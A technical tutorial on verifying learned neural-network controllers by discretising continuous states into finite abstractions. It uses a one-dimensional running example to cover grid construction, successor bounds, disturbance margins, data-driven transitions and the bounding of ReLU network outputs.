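# Verifying learned controllers with finite abstractions: discretising continuous states and observations

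## What has to be proved about a learned controller, and why a finite model helps

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that steers a physical system and is trained rather than derived from equations. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots among the current uses of such controllers. Verifying one means proving that the system it steers behaves acceptably in every situation its designers allow for. Positions, speeds and angles vary continuously, so there are infinitely many situations and they cannot be checked one at a time. One family of methods divides the continuous space into finitely many regions, called cells, builds a finite model from them, and checks that model exhaustively.

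### The closed loop

The controller and the system it steers, which control engineers call the plant, act on each other in a cycle. A sensor measures the plant's state. The network turns the reading into an action, the action changes the plant, and the plant arrives at its next state, which the sensor measures in turn. This cycle is the closed loop. Write x_t for the state at step t, h for the sensor, N for the network and P for the plant:

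y_t = h(x_t),  u_t = N(y_t),  x_{t+1} = P(x_t, u_t).

The running example has a single number as its state, and the sensor reads that number exactly. The plant is x⁺ = 1.2x + u, where x⁺ is the next state and u the action. Left alone, with u = 0, the state grows by a fifth at every step: from 1 it passes 2 at the fourth step. The controller is a network with two neurons of the commonest type, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which computes relu(y) = max(y, 0):

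u = −0.8·relu(x) + 0.8·relu(−x).

For positive x the second term is zero, and for negative x the first term is zero, so u = −0.8x in both cases. Any state that starts in [−2, 2] must stay there. Substituting the controller into the plant gives x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.8x = 0.4x, so the state shrinks towards zero at every step and the closed loop is safe. The example is useful because we already know the system is safe, so if a method fails to prove it, the failure comes from the method.

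### Why a fact about the network is not enough

Most verification tools for neural networks work in the open loop, meaning they certify the network in isolation. They check whether every input in a given region leads to an output that meets a given condition. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a robot that must never choose "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, for any sensor noise within a stated bound. The survey describes these tools as the most mature class in the field.

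In the running example, the controller always pushes the state towards zero, since u is negative when x is positive and positive when x is negative. Proving this would not show that the state stays in [−2, 2], because the property covers only the controller, and how strong the push must be depends on the plant. The controller u = −0.1x has the same property, but it gives x⁺ = 1.1x, so a state that starts at 1 leaves [−2, 2] within eight steps.

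The same gap appears in aircraft collision avoidance. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype system for unmanned aircraft made up of 45 networks. They proved that 42 of these never answer "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead under specified conditions, so they always command a turn. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks in a closed loop with a model of the aircraft. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every command and an intruder that flies straight, they found near mid-air collisions. In one, the network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow for the turn to help. In another, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network commands a turn that takes it back in. These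 results are consistent with the earlier theorem, which covered only the networks' commands.

An open-loop proof can be enough if someone has first used the plant's equations to work out which property of the network would suffice. In the running example, the property is that 1.2x + u lies in [−2, 2] for every x in [−2, 2]. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug delivery, describes a method called VerSAILLE that works this way. It starts from a set of control actions already proved safe for unlimited time and derives from it a specification that the network has to meet.

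### Safety, reach-avoid and feasibility

Safety is a property of whole trajectories. Given a set X₀ of starting states and a set of unsafe states, the closed loop is safe if, for every x₀ in X₀ and every step t ≥ 0, the state x_t lies outside the unsafe set. Marzari and colleagues use this definition. A single trajectory that starts in X₀ and enters the unsafe set is enough to show that the loop is unsafe. The definition applies only to the states at each step, so it does not rule out a collision between two steps unless the plant model covers the motion in between.

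Reach-avoid properties require a system to reach a goal as well as stay safe, because a robot that never moves may be safe but useless. The version given by Akinwande and colleagues has a last step T and two conditions. First, for every starting state there must be some step t ≤ T at which the system is in the goal set. This step may differ between starting states, but if disturbances make several outcomes possible from the same start, all of them must be in the goal set at the same step. Second, the system must be outside the unsafe set at every step up to T. The unsafe set may change over time, as it does when an obstacle moves. Suppose the goal set in the running example is [−0.1, 0.1]. The slowest start is 2, which goes to 0.8, 0.32, 0.128 and 0.0512, so the property holds for T = 4 and fails for T = 3.

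A state, an observation or the content of a controller's memory is feasible if it can arise when the controller runs from an allowed start. In the running example, the state 3 is infeasible, and 1.5 is feasible only as a starting state, because after one step the state is always in [−0.8, 0.8]. Feasibility matters because a wrong action in an infeasible situation does no harm but can still make a proof fail. This problem is worst for networks with memory. Marzari and colleagues count a violation in such a network only if some real history of interaction produces the memory content that leads to the unsafe action, and the usual methods cannot distinguish such contents from impossible ones.

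### Why neither testing nor a general algorithm settles the question

Simulation can test only finitely many of the infinitely many possible starting states. Bak and Tran measured how well random simulation finds collisions in the aircraft case, where they already knew that collisions existed. They ran a hundred batches of random encounters, each with 1.5 million encounters, the number that developers had used in an earlier risk assessment. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. With the aircraft closing in altitude as well, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the hundred batches contained none. Random simulation also found only the easy collisions. In the second setting, none of them involved the controlled aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, whereas Bak and Tran's systematic search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

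A cleverer search for failures, called falsification, finds more of them, but a search that finds none does not prove that none exist. Ideally, an algorithm would take any network, any plant, a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states, and always determine correctly whether the controlled plant can reach an unsafe state from a starting state.

No algorithm can decide in general whether a system controlled by a neural network reaches a given set of states. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved this for ReLU networks, even with a trivial plant, a single starting state, and a network with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. Their proof uses two-counter machines, which hold a line number and two counters. Each line of a machine's program adds one to a counter, subtracts one, jumps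 to another line if a counter is zero, or stops. No algorithm can decide for all such machines whether they ever stop. For any such machine, the proof constructs a network that takes the line number and the two counters as inputs and outputs their values after one instruction. The network has a block for each instruction, and all blocks run in parallel. Only the block for the current line changes the values, and the output layer subtracts the surplus copies produced by the others. The plant's next state is simply the network's output, P(x, u) = u. The closed loop therefore simulates the machine and reaches the "stop" line exactly if the machine stops, so an algorithm that decided reachability would also decide halting.

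The problem remains undecidable when the state is confined to a bounded region, as it is in real plants, instead of containing counters that can grow without limit. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves this for ReLU networks with at most four neurons per layer whose states never leave the cube [0, 1]⁴, by storing a machine's memory in the digits of a real number. Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable but still hard. If the problem's size is measured by the step count itself, the problem is NP-complete, and every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. If the size is measured by the number of digits in the step count, the problem is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

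These are worst-case results about exact real numbers. Bournez and colleagues say that their simulation needs an exact encoding and is not a claim about robustness, and neither proof gives reason to think that a controller trained to land a drone behaves like a counter machine. The theorems rule out a method that works for every system, but not methods that work on many systems and sometimes fail to reach an answer.

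### A finite model that contains all real behaviour

Undecidability is no obstacle if we require only that a method be sound, meaning that its verdict "safe" is always true of the system as modelled. A sound method may return "don't know" whenever it cannot reach a verdict. But a method that always returns "don't know" is also sound, which is why precision will matter so much.

A finite abstraction divides the state space into cells and treats each cell as one state of a new, finite model. The model has an arrow from cell A to cell B whenever some real state in A can move in one step to some real state in B. Computing the arrows is a separate problem, but including extra ones does not threaten soundness, whereas missing one does. The cells that contain starting states are marked, as are those that contain unsafe states. The result is a discrete transition system, which can be checked with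 a classical technique called model checking. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes this technique as the exhaustive exploration of every possible execution.

The model is an over-approximation, meaning it contains every behaviour the real system can produce and possibly more. This is a stronger requirement than being close to the system. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) likewise distinguishes an abstraction, which must have a definite relation to the concrete system, from an approximation. A simulator with a tiny error at each step may be an excellent approximation and still miss a trajectory that violates the property to be proved.

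The model is sound because it has an arrow for each step of any real trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, so the cells containing these states form a path in the model. If no path leads from a starting cell to an unsafe cell, then no real trajectory leads from a starting state to an unsafe one. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, rest their guarantee for aircraft networks on this step. Because the model is finite, safety can also be checked over unlimited time. The check begins with the set of starting cells and repeatedly adds every cell that an arrow leads to from the set. The set can only grow, so it stops growing after at most as many rounds as there are cells, and it then contains every cell that a real trajectory can ever reach.

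A path to danger in the model does not by itself prove that the real system can reach danger, because the path may use behaviour that only the model has. A path that does so is called a spurious counterexample, and even the running example produces them in two ways.

A single arrow can be spurious. If [0, 2] is one cell and we bound the plant and the network separately, then 1.2x lies between 0 and 2.4 and u lies between −1.6 and 0, so their sum lies between −1.6 and 2.4. The model must then include an arrow that leaves the safe set. This arrow comes from combining x = 2 with u = 0, which the network outputs only at x = 0. The real next states fill only [0, 0.8].

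A path in the model may also match no real trajectory even though each of its arrows matches a real transition. Take the cell [0.1, 0.3], with the goal [−0.1, 0.1] next to it. The state 0.29 moves to 0.116, which is still in the cell, so the cell correctly has an arrow to itself. A path in the model can repeat that arrow forever and never reach the goal, but the real state moves next to 0.0464, which is in the goal. The model does not record where in a cell the state has landed, so a path can combine steps that no single trajectory can take in succession.

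Smaller cells help against both, but more of them are needed. No schedule of refinement can succeed on every safe system, however. This follows from another result of Schilling and Zimmermann. For a broad class of plants, including piecewise linear ones and the trivial one used in their proof, they give a procedure that finds a path to the target if one exists and otherwise runs forever. If a second procedure could confirm every safe system in that class, we could run both side by side until one finished, and the problem would be decidable after all.

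### Three things called quantisation

Quantising replaces a continuous value with one of finitely many representatives, such as the centre of its cell. Researchers working on learned controllers use the word for the plant's states, the network's inputs and the arithmetic inside the network. A proof about one of these does not apply to another.

A finite abstraction quantises the states only in the proof. The aircraft or robot runs unchanged, and the abstraction's transitions account for every state in each cell. Bak and Tran use "state quantization" to mean changing the system itself so that the controller computes its command from a rounded version of the plant's state. Their safety proofs cover this altered system, and they warn that the original may be unsafe even when the quantised one is safe.

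Input quantisation places a rounding function q in front of the network, so that f(x) becomes f(q(x)). Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, proposed it for the aircraft networks because it reduces any open-loop question to running the network on a finite list of inputs. A single processor core ran through their list of 860,672 inputs in less than a second. This too changes the controller. If the running example rounds x to the nearest multiple of 0.5, every state less than 0.25 from zero produces the action 0, and the state drifts outwards until it passes that distance. The system remains safe, since the rounding shifts the next state by at most 0.2, but it no longer settles at zero. The plant's state also remains continuous, so a closed-loop proof needs more than a complete list of the network's inputs and outputs.

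Arithmetic quantisation, which is common in industry, means running the network with low-precision numbers to save computation. Most verifiers idealise the network as a function on exact real numbers and ignore rounding errors, so their results may not hold for the low-precision version. Verifying that version directly is harder in theory. According to *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020), the problem is PSPACE-hard when the specification refers to individual bits, whereas it is NP-complete for the idealised network. When there are few enough inputs to list, Jia and Rinard suggest a simpler method: running the deployed implementation on every input, so that the check includes rounding errors.

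## Building the grid and its transitions

Building the abstraction starts with choosing the region to cover, the cells that divide it and the time step. For each cell, the construction then bounds where the plant can go in one step and adds a transition to every cell that the bound touches. This includes every transition that soundness requires.

### Region, cells and time step

Finitely many bounded cells cannot cover an unbounded space, so the grid covers a bounded region, and the builder must decide how to model a state that leaves it. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, cover everything outside the region with unbounded cells called overflow symbols. In a safety proof these cells count as unsafe even if nothing dangerous lies there, because the model contains no information about what the system does next. In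 the running example the region is the safe set [−2, 2], and the overflow cells are x < −2 and x > 2. An angle needs no overflow cell, since the grid can wrap round after a full turn.

Cells are usually boxes, with one interval per coordinate. Two corner points describe a box, and checking whether two boxes overlap takes only a few comparisons. Reissig and colleagues tested their method on a vehicle that has to patrol a maze. Its state is two position coordinates and a heading. They used 91,035 cells, each 0.2 wide in each position coordinate and about 0.18 radians wide in heading, and allowed 49 combinations of speed and steering angle. The model had 37.3 million transitions, about eight for each pair of cell and action, and took 2.25 seconds to compute.

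The cells can differ in width. *Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems via Feedback Refinement Relation* (Ren and Dimarogonas, 2020) uses cells that widen with distance from the origin. With its parameter η set to 1/3, each cell is twice as wide as its inner neighbour. This reduces the number of cells needed when the task requires precision only near a target at the origin. The number of cells rises steeply with the number of coordinates, as calculated in a later section.

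The plant usually moves continuously, while a digital controller reads the state and updates its action every τ seconds, which is normally also the model's time step. If τ is very short compared with the time needed to cross a cell, some states remain in their cell after a step, so most cells get a transition to themselves, which can block a reach-avoid proof. If τ is long, states that start in the same cell have more time to spread out, so the bound on their successors widens.

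### Bounding the successors of a cell

Four methods are commonly used to bound where the plant can go in one step if it starts in a box [a, b], with centre c and half-widths r, and the action u stays constant.

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in the plant's formula with an interval:

[a, b] + [a′, b′] = [a + a′, b + b′],  [a, b] − [a′, b′] = [a − b′, b − a′].

Software can apply interval arithmetic to almost any plant written as a formula. But interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as independent, so its bounds can be too wide. If x lies in [0, 1], it bounds x − x by [−1, 1], although the true value is always 0.

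A Lipschitz constant L limits how far apart two states can be after one step, relative to how far apart they started:

‖P(x, u) − P(y, u)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖.

Every successor of the cell then lies within L‖r‖ of P(c, u), the successor of the centre. If the plant is given by ẋ = f(x, u) and L is the Lipschitz constant of f, the factor for one step is e^{Lτ}, as in the construction of Ren and Dimarogonas. The method needs only one number besides the centre's successor, but that number is set by the worst direction. Since e^{Lτ} is never less than one, the bound never shrinks. For ẋ = −x, L is 1 and the bound grows by a factor of e^τ, even though the distance between real trajectories shrinks by a factor of e^{−τ}.

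Growth bounds keep more detail. In the version of Reissig and colleagues, a growth bound β(r, u) gives a separate limit for each coordinate and each action. For a differentiable f without disturbances,

β(r, u) = e^{L(u)τ} r,

where L(u) is now a matrix. Its diagonal entries are upper bounds on ∂f_i/∂x_i, with the sign kept, and its other entries are upper bounds on the absolute values |∂f_i/∂x_j|. These bounds must hold everywhere the state can travel during the step. The successors lie in the box with half-widths β(r, u) around the point that the plant reaches from c. For ẋ = −x the single entry is −1, so the growth bound shrinks by e^{−τ}, exactly as the real trajectories do.

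Using a separate matrix for each action can determine whether a proof succeeds. In the vehicle example, Reissig and colleagues replaced these matrices with one that covered all 49 actions. The model remained sound, but the number of transitions rose by 16 per cent to 43.3 million, and the patrol problem no longer had a solution in the model.

If the plant is monotone, the corners a and b of a cell [a, b] are enough to bound its successors. A plant is monotone if x ≤ y in every coordinate implies P(x, u) ≤ P(y, u) in every coordinate. All successors of the cell then lie in the box [P(a, u), P(b, u)]. This is the smallest box that contains them, because the plant reaches both of its corners. The method needs no constants, but it applies only to monotone plants. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) lists chemical reactions and traffic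 networks among the areas where monotone systems occur. Where several methods apply, a builder can intersect their bounds, since each contains every successor.

A learned controller complicates this, because its action varies within the cell. If the network outputs one of a finite list of commands, the builder needs only one bound for each command it can output in that cell. If the output is continuous, the builder bounds it over the whole cell, then propagates that interval of actions through the plant. The next section explains how to bound the network's output tightly.

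### The running example with two cells and with four

The table shows how cell width affects such bounds in the running example. The first row repeats the earlier case, where bounding 1.2x and u separately produces a spurious arrow out of [0, 2]. The other two rows use cells half as wide. The cells on the negative side mirror those in the table.

| Cell | 1.2x | u | Bound on the next state | Leaves [−2, 2]? |
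|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | [0, 2.4] | [−1.6, 0] | [−1.6, 2.4] | yes |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1.2] | [−0.8, 0] | [−0.8, 1.2] | no |
| [1, 2] | [1.2, 2.4] | [−1.6, −0.8] | [−0.4, 1.6] | no |

With the two cells [−2, 0] and [0, 2], each cell has an arrow out of the region, so the proof fails. With four cells of width 1, every arrow leads to one of the four, so together they form an invariant set, meaning a set that the closed loop never leaves. Safety therefore holds for all time. The largest real successor is 0.8 with either grid, but the separate bounds add 0.8 times the cell's width, which gives 2.4 for width 2 and 1.6 for width 1.

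Instead of using smaller cells, a builder can split a cell only to compute its bound and leave the grid unchanged, as Reissig and colleagues point out. Splitting [0, 2] into [0, 1] and [1, 2] gives the bounds [−0.8, 1.2] and [−0.4, 1.6], which together cover [−0.8, 1.6]. The two-cell model then has no arrow out of the region and is enough to prove the same result. The extra work happens once, when the arrows are computed, and the finite model stays small.

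### What happens between samples

The arrows describe the state only at times 0, τ, 2τ and so on, so a proof based on them covers only these instants. Meyer, Rungger and colleagues (2017) note this about their own guarantees in *Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers*. At the highest speed and sharpest steering on its list, the vehicle in the maze travels about 0.32 units during one step of 0.3 seconds, which is more than one and a half cell widths. It could pass through a wall thinner than that without being inside it at any sampled instant.

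One fix is to tighten the specification by enlarging the unsafe set. If the state moves no faster than v, it is always within vτ/2 of the sample just before or just after. Proving that the samples avoid the unsafe set enlarged by vτ/2 in every direction therefore proves that the state avoids the original set between samples. For the vehicle, this margin is 0.16.

The alternative is to bound all the states the system can pass through from each cell during the step, and to check whether that set overlaps the unsafe set. This takes more computation but avoids using the same margin for every cell, based on the highest speed in any of them. Computing a growth bound requires a set that contains all motion during the step, so part of this computation is already done.

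### Margins for disturbances and errors

Wind, friction and errors in the equations all push the plant away from its predicted successor. If the push on each coordinate of ẋ stays within known limits ±w, the plant satisfies ẋ ∈ f(x, u) + [−w, w], and the growth bound of Reissig and colleagues gains a second term:

β(r, u) = e^{L(u)τ} r + ∫₀^τ e^{L(u)s} w ds.

The integral adds up the disturbance during the step, including the growth of its earlier effects. The margin is simpler for a plant that already moves in discrete steps. If the running example becomes x⁺ = 1.2x + u + d with |d| ≤ D, each bound widens by D at both ends. The largest four-cell bound, 1.6, then stays below 2 for any D less than 0.4. The real loop's undisturbed successors never exceed 0.8, so it tolerates disturbances up to 1.2, three times what the four-cell model proves.

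A margin for model error protects the proof only if it is at least as large as the true error everywhere in the region. This is hard to establish when the model is learned. In *Binary Combinatorial Optimization-based Path Planning and Optimal Transition Control*, Farid and Jungers replace unknown plant dynamics with a ReLU network and use the regions on which the network is linear as cells. Their definition requires a guaranteed error bound over the whole operating region. A small training error does not provide this bound, because it measures the error only at the recorded points.

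Errors in the sensor need different treatment, because adding them to the next state as a disturbance can yield a false proof. Reissig and colleagues give an example in which a plant has two intermediate states, b and c, that the sensor cannot tell apart. The correct action is 1 in b and 0 in c. A model that adds the error to the plant's motion moves the state at random between b and c but gives the controller the correct state, so in the model the controller reaches its goal. The real plant can remain in c forever while the sensor keeps reporting b and the controller keeps applying 1. The sound treatment is to relate each real state to every cell that a faulty reading could indicate. For a network that receives the reading directly, this means bounding its outputs over the cell enlarged by the sensor error.

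### The relation between the plant and the model

The conditions on the model's transitions depend on whether the controller already exists. For a fixed controller, there must be a simulation relation between real states and cells. This means that every starting state must belong to a starting cell, and whenever x belongs to cell q and the closed loop moves from x to x′, the model must have a transition from q to some cell that contains x′. Every real trajectory then has a matching path in the model, so a single missing transition can make a "safe" verdict false.

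The same model can also be used to construct a controller by choosing an action for each cell. Plain simulation is too weak for this, because an arrow may stand for one of several outcomes of an action, and the controller cannot choose which one occurs. A search that treats every arrow as a free choice could plan a route that works only if certain outcomes happen to occur.

An alternating simulation relation requires that, for every action available in the model, the plant has an action whose possible outcomes each match some outcome in the model. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) traces the idea to 1998 work by Alur and colleagues.

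Reissig and colleagues found two practical defects in controllers built this way. The first is that the matching action may depend on the exact state. In one of their examples, two plant states share a label, but action 1 is right in one and action 0 in the other. An alternating simulation exists, yet a controller that receives only the label can choose the wrong action and leave the plant where it is. The second defect arises when cells overlap, so that one plant state has several labels. The model may have a transition to only one of these labels, so the controller must keep track of which label the model has reached. In effect, the controller has to contain the abstraction, which can have millions of states and billions of transitions.

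Their remedy is the feedback refinement relation. Write F(x, u) for the set of possible next states of the plant, F̂(q, u) for the successors of cell q in the model, and Q(x) for the cells that x belongs to. For every x and every q in Q(x), two conditions must hold:

1. every action allowed in q is also allowed in x;
2. for every such action u, Q(F(x, u)) ⊆ F̂(q, u).

The plant uses the same action as the model, and every cell that contains a possible next state must be a successor in the model. A controller that works on the model then works on the plant when a quantiser is placed in front of it to turn the state into a cell label. Reissig and colleagues also proved that if every controller for the model is to carry over in this way, the relation between plant and model must be of this kind, called a feedback refinement relation. *CSymPlan* (2026) applies the method to robot arms with many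 joints.

The unsafe and goal sets must also be translated conservatively. A cell counts as unsafe if it touches the unsafe set at all, but as a goal only if it lies entirely inside the goal set.

Feedback refinement applies to a learned controller only if the network acts on the cell label. Suppose the running example's network receives the centre of the cell containing x instead of x itself. It then outputs −0.8 everywhere in [0, 2], and the next state lies in [−0.8, 1.6], so two cells are enough for a proof. This proof covers only the quantised controller. Synthesis can also help with a network that sees the exact state. For a safety problem, the finite model yields the complete list of safe actions in each cell. Meyer and colleagues show that any controller that always picks from this list is safe, so we only need to prove that the network always picks from it.

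### Transitions from data

All of these bounds rely on the plant's equations or on constants derived from them. A data-driven abstraction instead uses recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The difficulty is drawing conclusions about unrecorded states. Samari and colleagues distinguish three grounds for doing so: statistics, Lipschitz constants and known structure.

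The statistical method, called the scenario approach, draws N states independently at random and fits the unknown quantities of the abstraction so that the required conditions hold at every sample. For a convex fitting problem with k unknowns, a sufficient number of samples is

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + k).

The fitted conditions then fail, with confidence at least 1 − δ, for at most a fraction ε of states, measured by the distribution that produced the samples. Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra samples. With k = 3 and ε = 0.01, lowering δ from one in a million to one in ten billion raises N from 3,364 to 5,206. Lowering ε takes many more, since ε = 0.001 requires 52,052 samples at the higher confidence, and ε = 0 would require infinitely many. The remaining fraction matters for safety even when the plant has no randomness, because one per cent of the states could be a strip right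 beside the unsafe set, and the controller might steer into that strip on every run.

A Lipschitz constant L removes this fraction. The experimenter starts the plant at the centre of each cell, applies each action once, and records the successor. If L is valid and the measurements are exact, every other successor from that cell under the same action lies within L‖r‖ of the recorded one. For a deterministic plant, the result is certain. However, ten cells per coordinate in a six-dimensional system already require a million starts for each action. L must also be known. The largest ratio found in the data is only a lower bound on L, so using it as L can make the model unsound.

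When the plant is random, the guarantee again needs a confidence level. *DARSY* (2026), a tool for plants with unknown dynamics and random noise, combines recorded steps with a Lipschitz assumption to produce a controller and a lower bound on the probability that the controller succeeds. This bound is correct only with a chosen confidence, which the paper calls unavoidable for any method that uses finitely many samples. That holds for noisy plants, where the method must also learn from the data how the noise behaves, but not for a deterministic plant sampled in every cell. The section on random disturbances covers the transition probabilities in such models.

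Known structure can greatly reduce the data needed. If the plant is monotone, the recorded successors of a cell's two corners bound the successors of all other points in the cell, without a Lipschitz constant. If the plant is linear and the measurements have no noise, a single short run can be enough. Suppose we know only that the running example has the form x⁺ = ax + bu. A step from 1 to 1.2 with u = 0 gives a = 1.2, and a step from 1.2 to 2.44 with u = 1 then gives b = 1. These values are exact only because the assumed form is correct.

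Another line of work samples whole trajectories. *Abstraction Learning with Guarantees* (Coppola, 2026) builds finite models from output sequences of limited length. The guarantee extends beyond that length only with some prior knowledge of the system. The thesis applies this method to a charging controller for lithium-ion batteries, which was trained by reinforcement learning and tested on a detailed electrochemical model. The corresponding paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems* (2025), guarantees that the abstraction contains a new trajectory of the sampled length with probability at least 1 − ε. The chance that this guarantee is wrong can be as low as one in a million, but ε itself depends on the data and can be much larger. The guarantee assumes that new starting states come from the same distribution as the sampled ones.

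Scale remains the main obstacle. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) splits the model into smaller linked parts, which leaves fewer probabilities to estimate. With the same data and confidence level, this produced more compact models and tighter bounds than leaving the model undivided. The paper still describes high-dimensional systems as a challenge.

### Typical errors and how they show

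Running the plant only from the centre of each cell, and drawing one arrow to the cell where it lands, can certify an unsafe system as safe unless the proof allows for the distance between real and modelled trajectories. Samari and colleagues describe models of this kind, which come with a separate bound on that distance. The weak controller u = −0.1x, which gives x⁺ = 1.1x, shows the problem on the four cells of width 1. The centre 1.5 moves to 1.65, which is still in [1, 2], and 0.5 moves to 0.55, still in [0, 1]. Every cell's only arrow leads back to itself, so the model appears safe forever, although the real state can move from 1.9 to 2.09.

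A few more samples per cell may not reveal the problem. The states 1.1, 1.5 and 1.8 move to 1.21, 1.65 and 1.98, all inside [1, 2], because only states above about 1.82 leave. It is a warning sign if almost every cell in the model has exactly one successor. One can test the model by drawing many random states from each cell, including its corners, running the real closed loop for one step from each, and checking that the model contains the corresponding arrow. One missing arrow proves that the model is unsound, but this test cannot prove soundness.

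Exits from the region can go missing when a program moves successors outside the grid to the nearest cell inside it. In the two-cell example, this cuts the bound [−1.6, 2.4] down to [−1.6, 2], so a proof that should fail appears to succeed. Switching the controller off exposes the error. With u = 0, the successors of [1, 2] fill [1.2, 2.4], so the model must have an arrow from that cell to outside the region.

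A program may instead discard successors outside the grid. With u = 0 and cells of width 0.25, the successors of [1.75, 2] fill [2.1, 2.4], so this cell is left with no successors. In synthesis, Reissig and colleagues use an empty successor list to mean that an action is forbidden in a cell, so the controller avoids that action there. When a fixed controller is being verified, however, an empty list makes the cell appear safe, because no path leads from it to danger. Every cell inside the region should therefore have at least one successor, and a program can check this before the analysis begins.

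## Accounting for the neural network in each cell

The bounds in the previous section need an action, or an interval of actions, for each cell. For a learned controller, the network produces the actions, and a loose bound on its output adds many spurious transitions to the model. If the network is already in service, the builder has to bound its output over each cell without changing the network. If the network has only a few inputs and the task tolerates some rounding of them, the builder can put a quantiser in front of it, so that one run gives the action for a whole cell. If the network has not been trained yet, the builder can make the cells part of it, so that it learns to act well despite them.

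### Bounding the output of an unchanged network

Each neuron in a ReLU network computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(z, 0). Interval propagation bounds these outputs over a whole cell, layer by layer. To find the largest possible z, it takes the upper end of every input with a positive weight and the lower end of every input with a negative weight. The opposite choice gives the smallest z. If z lies in [l, m], the neuron's output lies in [max(l, 0), max(m, 0)]. One pass takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but it treats the neurons as independent although they all depend on the same state.

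Linear relaxation keeps track of that dependence by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of two numbers. If l ≥ 0, then relu(z) = z throughout the cell, and if m ≤ 0, then relu(z) = 0. Both are linear, so nothing is lost. If l < 0 < m, the neuron is unstable: its graph has a kink inside the interval, and no single line fits it. The graph then lies between two lines:

αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ m(z − l)/(m − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

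The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (m, m). With l = −1 and m = 2, the line is 2(z + 1)/3. At z = 0 its value is 2/3, while the neuron outputs 0.

CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, works backwards from the quantity to be bounded. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with a positive coefficient by its upper line and each neuron with a negative coefficient by its lower line. It repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function of the state, and its maximum over a box lies at a corner.

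In the running example, both neurons are stable on the cell [0, 2], so relu(x) = x and relu(−x) = 0, which gives u = −0.8x exactly. If the verifier passes only the range of u, [−1.6, 0], to the plant step, the result is again [−1.6, 2.4] and the proof fails. If it passes the formula instead, the next state is 1.2x − 0.8x = 0.4x, which gives [0, 0.8], exactly the set of actual successors. Two cells are now enough, with no change to the controller.

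The cell [−1, 2] is harder, because both neurons are unstable there. For an upper bound on the next state, relu(x) has a negative coefficient and becomes αx, while relu(−x) becomes its upper line, (2 − x)/3:

1.2x + u ≤ 1.2x − 0.8αx + 0.8(2 − x)/3.

With α = 0, the right-hand side reaches 2.4, outside the safe set, at x = 2. With α = 1, it never exceeds 0.8, which is the true maximum. A good verifier therefore searches for the best slopes. The table compares the methods, using the best slopes for the relaxation.

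| Bound on the next state | From [0, 2] | From [−1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals for 1.2x and u | [−1.6, 2.4] | [−2.8, 3.2] |
| Linear relaxation of 1.2x + u | [0, 0.8] | [−0.54, 0.8] |
| Real successors | [0, 0.8] | [−0.4, 0.8] |

Standard tools check properties of a network's outputs, so keeping the link between x and u may mean building part of the plant into the network. One test problem in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) is to check whether an aircraft-taxiing controller stays close to a linear function of its input. The standard file format could not express such a condition, so the problem's designers added a connection that copies the input to the output layer, followed by one more linear layer. For the running example, such a layer would compute 1.2x + u. A nonlinear plant also needs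 linear bounds on its own functions, such as sines and products, and these bounds introduce further gaps.

Some networks score a finite list of commands and choose the one with the highest score. For these, the builder must determine which commands can have the highest score somewhere in the cell. If the verifier proves that command j scores higher than command i throughout the cell, the builder can remove every transition from that cell that relies on i. If the verifier runs out of time, the builder keeps i, which may add spurious transitions but cannot make the model unsound.

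### Exact solvers and the state of the tools

Linear relaxation loses precision only at unstable neurons. An exact solver avoids this by splitting each unstable neuron into two cases, z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0, and the neuron is linear in each. Splitting [−1, 2] at x = 0 gives successors in [−0.4, 0] and [0, 0.8], which together give the exact range. With k unstable neurons there can be 2^k combinations of cases, and a branch-and-bound solver tries to discard most of them early by bounding whole groups at once.

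Another exact method hands the problem to a mixed-integer optimiser. It describes an unstable neuron with output y by a switch δ that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ mδ,  y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

These conditions force y = 0 when δ = 0 and y = z when δ = 1. If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, they allow exactly the triangle between the graph and the upper line of the linear relaxation.

Exact solvers face the NP-completeness mentioned earlier, which Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* for conditions given as linear inequalities. A grid replaces one hard query with many easier ones, because a small cell usually leaves few neurons unstable. But the solver must then run on every cell, and at one second per cell, a million cells take more than eleven days on one processor.

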